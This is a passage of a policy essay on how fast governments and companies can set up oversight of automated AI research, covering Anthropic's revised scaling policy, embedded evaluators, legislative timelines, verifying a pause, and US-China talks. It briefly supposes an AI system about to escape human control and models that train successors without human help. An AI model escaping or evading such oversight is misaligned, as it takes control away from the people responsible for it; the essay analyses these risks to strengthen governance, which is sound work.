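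Critics of Anthropic's change accept that competition is real but say the company gave up too much. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Because Anthropic can rewrite the new policy whenever it likes, he sees it as a plan that outsiders must take on trust. He credits the policy with requiring approval from Anthropic's leaders, its board and the Trust before big advances in capability.

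Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks every developer should have to do. The critics' best argument is that Anthropic presents the industry-wide rules as what it would take to keep people safe, so by its own account anything less is not enough. thezvi cites Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic doesn't meet those rules even when it is ahead, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed. Anthropic could answer that following a rule alone puts a company at a disadvantage it wouldn't face if every company had to follow it. That explains why Anthropic might do less alone, but it doesn't show that doing less is safe.

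A pledge that depends on having a lead may also never apply. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are about level on Epoch AI's capability index, so neither company could claim a significant lead based on its released models. Their unreleased models might rank differently, but each company would have to guess what the other has. If both cautiously assume the other's models are strong, neither will think it is far enough ahead to stop.

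Outside evaluators could reduce the guessing. On 12 September Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed that outside reviewers work inside the leading companies, and named METR as a suitable candidate. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to ETV Bharat, Altman supported giving the evaluators access similar to an employee's. McCandlish says that METR's autumn study was separate from this commitment but shows why evaluators are a good idea.

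Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay in testing and deciding, because they would see a new model when the staff do instead of waiting for a risk report. They could also tell a company that its threshold is too vague while there is still time to fix it. But they couldn't build the safeguards faster or make a company stop. And if the company can remove the most informative evidence from what the evaluators publish, as Anthropic did with METR's study, its competitors and the public will still have to guess.

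## How long governments need to prepare

Anthropic could let METR in as an outside evaluator because its own leaders agreed. A government that wants every AI company to accept outside evaluators usually needs a law. The government has to notice the problem, agree on what to do, pass the law, hire people who understand the technology, and enforce the rules. Some of these stages can overlap, but for recent AI laws they have taken about two to seven years in total.

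### From a hearing to an enforced rule

Some American politicians noticed automated AI research early. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Representative Nathaniel Moran asked about the risks of such research at a House committee hearing in June 2025. His colleague Raja Krishnamoorthi was already working on a bill to make developers align AGI with human values.

But Congress was far from agreeing on what to do. That same month, senators tried to make federal broadband funding conditional on states not regulating AI for ten years. Opponents included Elizabeth Warren, Marjorie Taylor Greene and 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the plan, which left states free to regulate AI but created no federal rules.

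California needed two attempts to pass an AI safety law. A state senator introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. In March 2025, a group of experts advising the state recommended incident reporting, whistleblower protections and outside evaluation. Transformer's *California’s surprisingly good AI policy report* remarked that these recommendations sounded a lot like the vetoed bill. The experts warned that the opportunity to set up effective rules "may not remain open indefinitely". A narrower law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

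The European Union started earlier and took longer. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, with rules for particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, halfway through the negotiations, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Member states then had a year to name the authorities that would enforce it, and many missed the deadline.

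The bodies writing the technical standards were also late, which was a main reason the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties for high-risk uses. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the postponement had become law, eight months after the proposal. The EU can evidently legislate quickly, though relaxing a deadline is easier than creating duties that need new staff and standards.

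| Rules | First bill or proposal | Duties apply | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | February 2024 (SB 1047) | January 2026 | 1.9 years |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1.8 years |
| EU, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4.3 years |
| EU, high-risk uses such as hiring | April 2021 | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | 6.6 years |
| EU, high-risk AI in regulated products | April 2021 | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | 7.3 years |

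These waits don't include the time it took to notice the problem or the time needed for enforcement once the duties begin. A regulator may need another year or more to investigate a company and impose a fine.

### Which rules reach inside the companies

The postponement of the European duties shows how slowly regulators can move, but it did not remove a safeguard against automated AI research. The duties apply to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices.

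The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are more relevant, since they require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks they pose. But the Act exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether the work of an AI system that designs next year's product is essential to that product, so a company that used such a system only internally could argue that it was exempt.

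California's law requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act follows California's law in most respects, including its coverage of internal use, and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. How useful these audits are for overseeing automated research will depend largely on whether auditors can examine unreleased models. If Clark's forecast is right, there is a 30% chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor before the audits begin.

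California defines a catastrophe by its harm, such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Faster research is not in itself such a harm, so a company could double its pace and still truthfully tell the state that its internal models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR and Anthropic both judged the risk from the July models to be low, despite the acceleration.

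### What a delay costs in task length

If a quantity doubles at a steady rate, its growth during a delay is

growth = 2^(length of delay / doubling time)

Over 24 months, a quantity that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold.

| Delay | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
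| 16 months (the longer EU postponement) | 16 times | 4.9 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |

Starting from about 40 hours in autumn 2026, METR's time horizon would reach 2,560 hours in 24 months at the faster rate, which is more than a working year. At the slower rate, it would reach about 430 hours, or two and a half working months. The time horizon of OpenAI's leading model grew by almost as much as the faster rate implies, about 60-fold, in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while the EU was finishing its AI Act and preparing to apply it.

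Governments can save time by letting stages overlap. Suppose a government needs 18 months to pass a law and then six months to hire staff. If it hires them while the legislature is still debating, the process takes 18 months instead of 24, and at the faster rate the horizon grows 23-fold instead of 64-fold. The EU did some of this when it set up its AI Office months before the Act entered into force.

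A 64-fold increase in AI's time horizon over two years would not necessarily make AI 64 times as dangerous. Suppose a particular break-in would take a skilled hacker 20 hours. On METR's usual curve, a model with a 5-hour horizon would succeed about 23% of the time. A model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed 64% of the time, and one with a 2,560-hour horizon 98% of the time. The 64-fold increase from 40 to 2,560 hours therefore makes this break-in only about one and a half times as likely to succeed. But longer horizons could also make much worse crimes possible. The danger also depends on what the model can access, what it tries to do, and how well defenders use the same technology. The growth in horizons is a guide to how outdated a rule's assumptions about AI may be when it takes effect, but not to how much harm will result.

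### The case for waiting

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people could change its course easily, but they can't yet foresee its harmful effects. By the time they know the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. An AI company could still rearrange its research around human researchers today. That would be much harder after AI had done most of the work for five years and the company had stopped hiring and training people to do it.

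The dilemma also gives governments a reason to wait, because rules they write too early may be wrong. The Commission's 2021 proposal was out of date before it became law. The Act now presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then two years later a company could train an equally capable model with a ninth as much computing, which might put it below the threshold.

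Rules also cost money. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump as saying he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Smaller companies may have to spend a larger share of their revenue to comply. If an audit costs $5 million a year, it would take 0.01% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 10% at a company with $50 million. That gives an established company a reason to welcome strict rules and to help write them.

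These are good reasons not to write detailed rules for a kind of AI that does not exist yet, but they are weaker reasons for doing nothing. Waiting helps only if the government learns something in the meantime, and most of the relevant evidence is inside the companies. Much of it will stay there unless someone requires the companies to share it. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct and whose mistakes show up quickly. A reporting duty that expires after three years unless lawmakers renew it fits that advice well, unlike a licensing system for the whole industry.

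### What it would take to verify a pause

A single country can require reports, but a pause would have to include companies in several countries. In its June essay, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way that outsiders could verify. Without verification, a company that pauses can't know whether its rivals have paused too, and one that secretly carries on could take the lead. An agreement to pause would also have to settle what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Scientific American noted that Anthropic offered few specifics about how such coordination would work.

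Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can build a verification system. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles in about three years while inspectors from the other side watched. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The negotiations took six years and followed more than a decade of arms control work between the two governments, and Anthropic admits that "we don't have that long".

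A pause in AI development would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, where inspectors could count the weapons and watch factory gates, because the chips that train a frontier model have many legitimate uses. A pause in training would be easier to check than a pause in automated research, since a frontier training run occupies a large cluster of chips for weeks or months and uses a lot of power. AI research agents can run on the same chips as agents that serve customers, and the two look much the same from outside.

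In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Gordon Goldstein (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Anthropic understated the obstacles to a global pause. He points out that the company's discussion never uses the word "China", although a global pause is impossible without Beijing. He adds that a pause would require monitoring the whole chip supply chain, including physical checks on where the chips go.

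Verification can be imperfect as long as it catches cheating before the cheater gains too much. A company that secretly kept improving its models at 26 points a year would gain 6.5 points if inspectors caught it after three months, and 26 if they caught it after a year. Frequent inspections that miss some violations could therefore be more useful than a very thorough one every year. The inspections also have to continue. Those under the missile treaty ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew from it in 2019 after accusing Russia of developing a banned missile.

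### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Little more happened until Xi and Trump met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start government talks on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports.

In September the United States and China created the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information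 the two sides would share.

A channel like this is harder to set up than it sounds. The consultant Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two sides would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. It therefore depends on domestic laws and hiring, which have taken states and the EU years.

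On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Afterwards, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi called for AI to always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". But on 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the military agreement would work.

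Six months of talks between the US and China have produced a dialogue, a planned incident channel and a principle for military AI. Nothing the two governments have announced limits how companies use AI to build AI. They are also still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

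In September, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China in AI by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A lead that long would allow a pause of several months, but Trump treats it as something to protect by not slowing down. He and Xi may discuss AI again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which both are expected to attend, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

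### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised to monitor the abilities and alignment of its models and to have an internal team check that its controls work. An independent auditor or evaluator would then assess the controls, and a committee of independent directors would make sure the company fixes any problems.

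IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord applies during training as well as after release. The accord also mentions that lawmakers might later turn its promises into law. But it is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. It lists hacking and biological and chemical threats but not automated AI research, so a company could keep every promise in it while its models improved four times as fast as before.

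On the same day, Trump ordered officials to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, or by 28 November. A definition would help later legislation, since a law has to state which systems it covers. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and will review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. That is quick for a government review, but at recent rates the time horizon could double in that time.

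Clayton had already rejected a pause. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes him comparing AI to aviation, where the government promoted the industry and safety at the same time. He also argued that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with harm from AI. Those laws may work well for a chatbot that gives a customer dangerous advice, but they are much less useful for a model that a company uses only in its own research, because there is no customer and a court would usually act only after somebody was harmed.

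The administration does not appear to have responded publicly to METR's study by the start of December. Trump had opposed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express, and the Shenzhen announcements two weeks after the study were about weapons and regulation in general. Clayton's report would be an obvious place to respond officially, or at least to establish which agency, if any, is responsible for checking such findings.

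### Governments in a hurry

Governments can act much faster in an emergency. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, and by 3 October the US Congress had authorised $700 billion to rescue the financial system, although the House had rejected the first version of the bill. If an AI system were clearly about to escape human control, governments might also act within weeks.

Governments have already acted quickly on AI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security. Goldstein reports that the order came on a Friday afternoon and did not define the concern. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline there for about a month.

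In all three cases, though, much of the preparation was already done. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve had staff who understood banks. Italy's regulator used the EU's data protection law, which had taken more than six years to go from proposal to enforcement. The Commerce Department could restrict who used a model, which is much simpler than judging whether Anthropic's research was accelerating dangerously. An agency with no legal power over internal research and no staff who could interpret the evidence could not act as fast, however urgent the situation.

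Governments also have to notice an emergency before they can respond to it. Bank failures and cyberattacks make the news, but a gradual speed-up inside a company may not. Acting fast has drawbacks too. The Commerce order affected every foreign user, including researchers and friendly governments, and people outside the government could not judge whether it made sense. The record of fast emergency action is strong evidence that governments can act quickly, but it doesn't justify waiting for an emergency to prepare.

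### Ways to shorten the wait

Mandatory reporting of internal AI use is the best place to start, because it is cheap, easy to repeal and useful even if AI progress slows down. Companies could tell a regulator in confidence how capable their best internal model is, how fast their models are improving, and how much compute their research agents use. Confidentiality would answer much of Anthropic's objection that publishing the evidence helps its competitors. The reports should be frequent, because an annual report could be almost a year out of date before the next one arrives. California's quarterly summaries provide a model, but they would need to cover the pace of research as well as the risk of catastrophe. A weakness is that companies write the reports themselves and could give vague answers if the questions aren't specific.

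Governments need staff who can understand those reports. Permanent experts would shorten the first stage and the last, because they could notice a change early and know how to investigate it. The British government announced an AI taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into a permanent institute that November, so a government can build such a team in less than a year if it has money and political support. Governments would have to compete with AI companies for these people, and some would later leave for jobs at the companies they had examined. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, but at the company's discretion, whereas government examiners could have a legal right of entry.

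A legislature can also pass a rule now that takes effect only when something measurable happens. The EU already does this with its threshold of 10^25 operations, which gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross it. A similar rule for AI research might require an outside audit once AI has made a company's progress 1.5 times as fast, and stricter safeguards at 3 times. Such a rule could apply within weeks of the trigger, whereas a legislature that started only then would take 22 months to put one into effect if it moved at New York's pace.

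Choosing what to measure is the hard part. METR's range for the acceleration at Anthropic was so wide that a single threshold of 2 times would have led to an argument about methods just when the government needed to act. A safer rule would attach light duties to a low threshold, where a false alarm does little harm, and require much stronger evidence for heavy ones. The rule should also state what happens if a company can't show that it is below the threshold.

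Rehearsals are the cheapest way to prepare. Officials could spend two days on an exercise in which a company reports that its newest model has trained a better successor without human help. They would have to decide who may order the company to stop, who checks that it has stopped, and who contacts the Chinese government. They would probably find that nobody has the authority to do some of these things. An exercise can reveal such gaps, but governments still have to fix them. In 2016 the British government rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans could not cope with one. Many of the gaps remained when COVID-19 arrived more than three years later.
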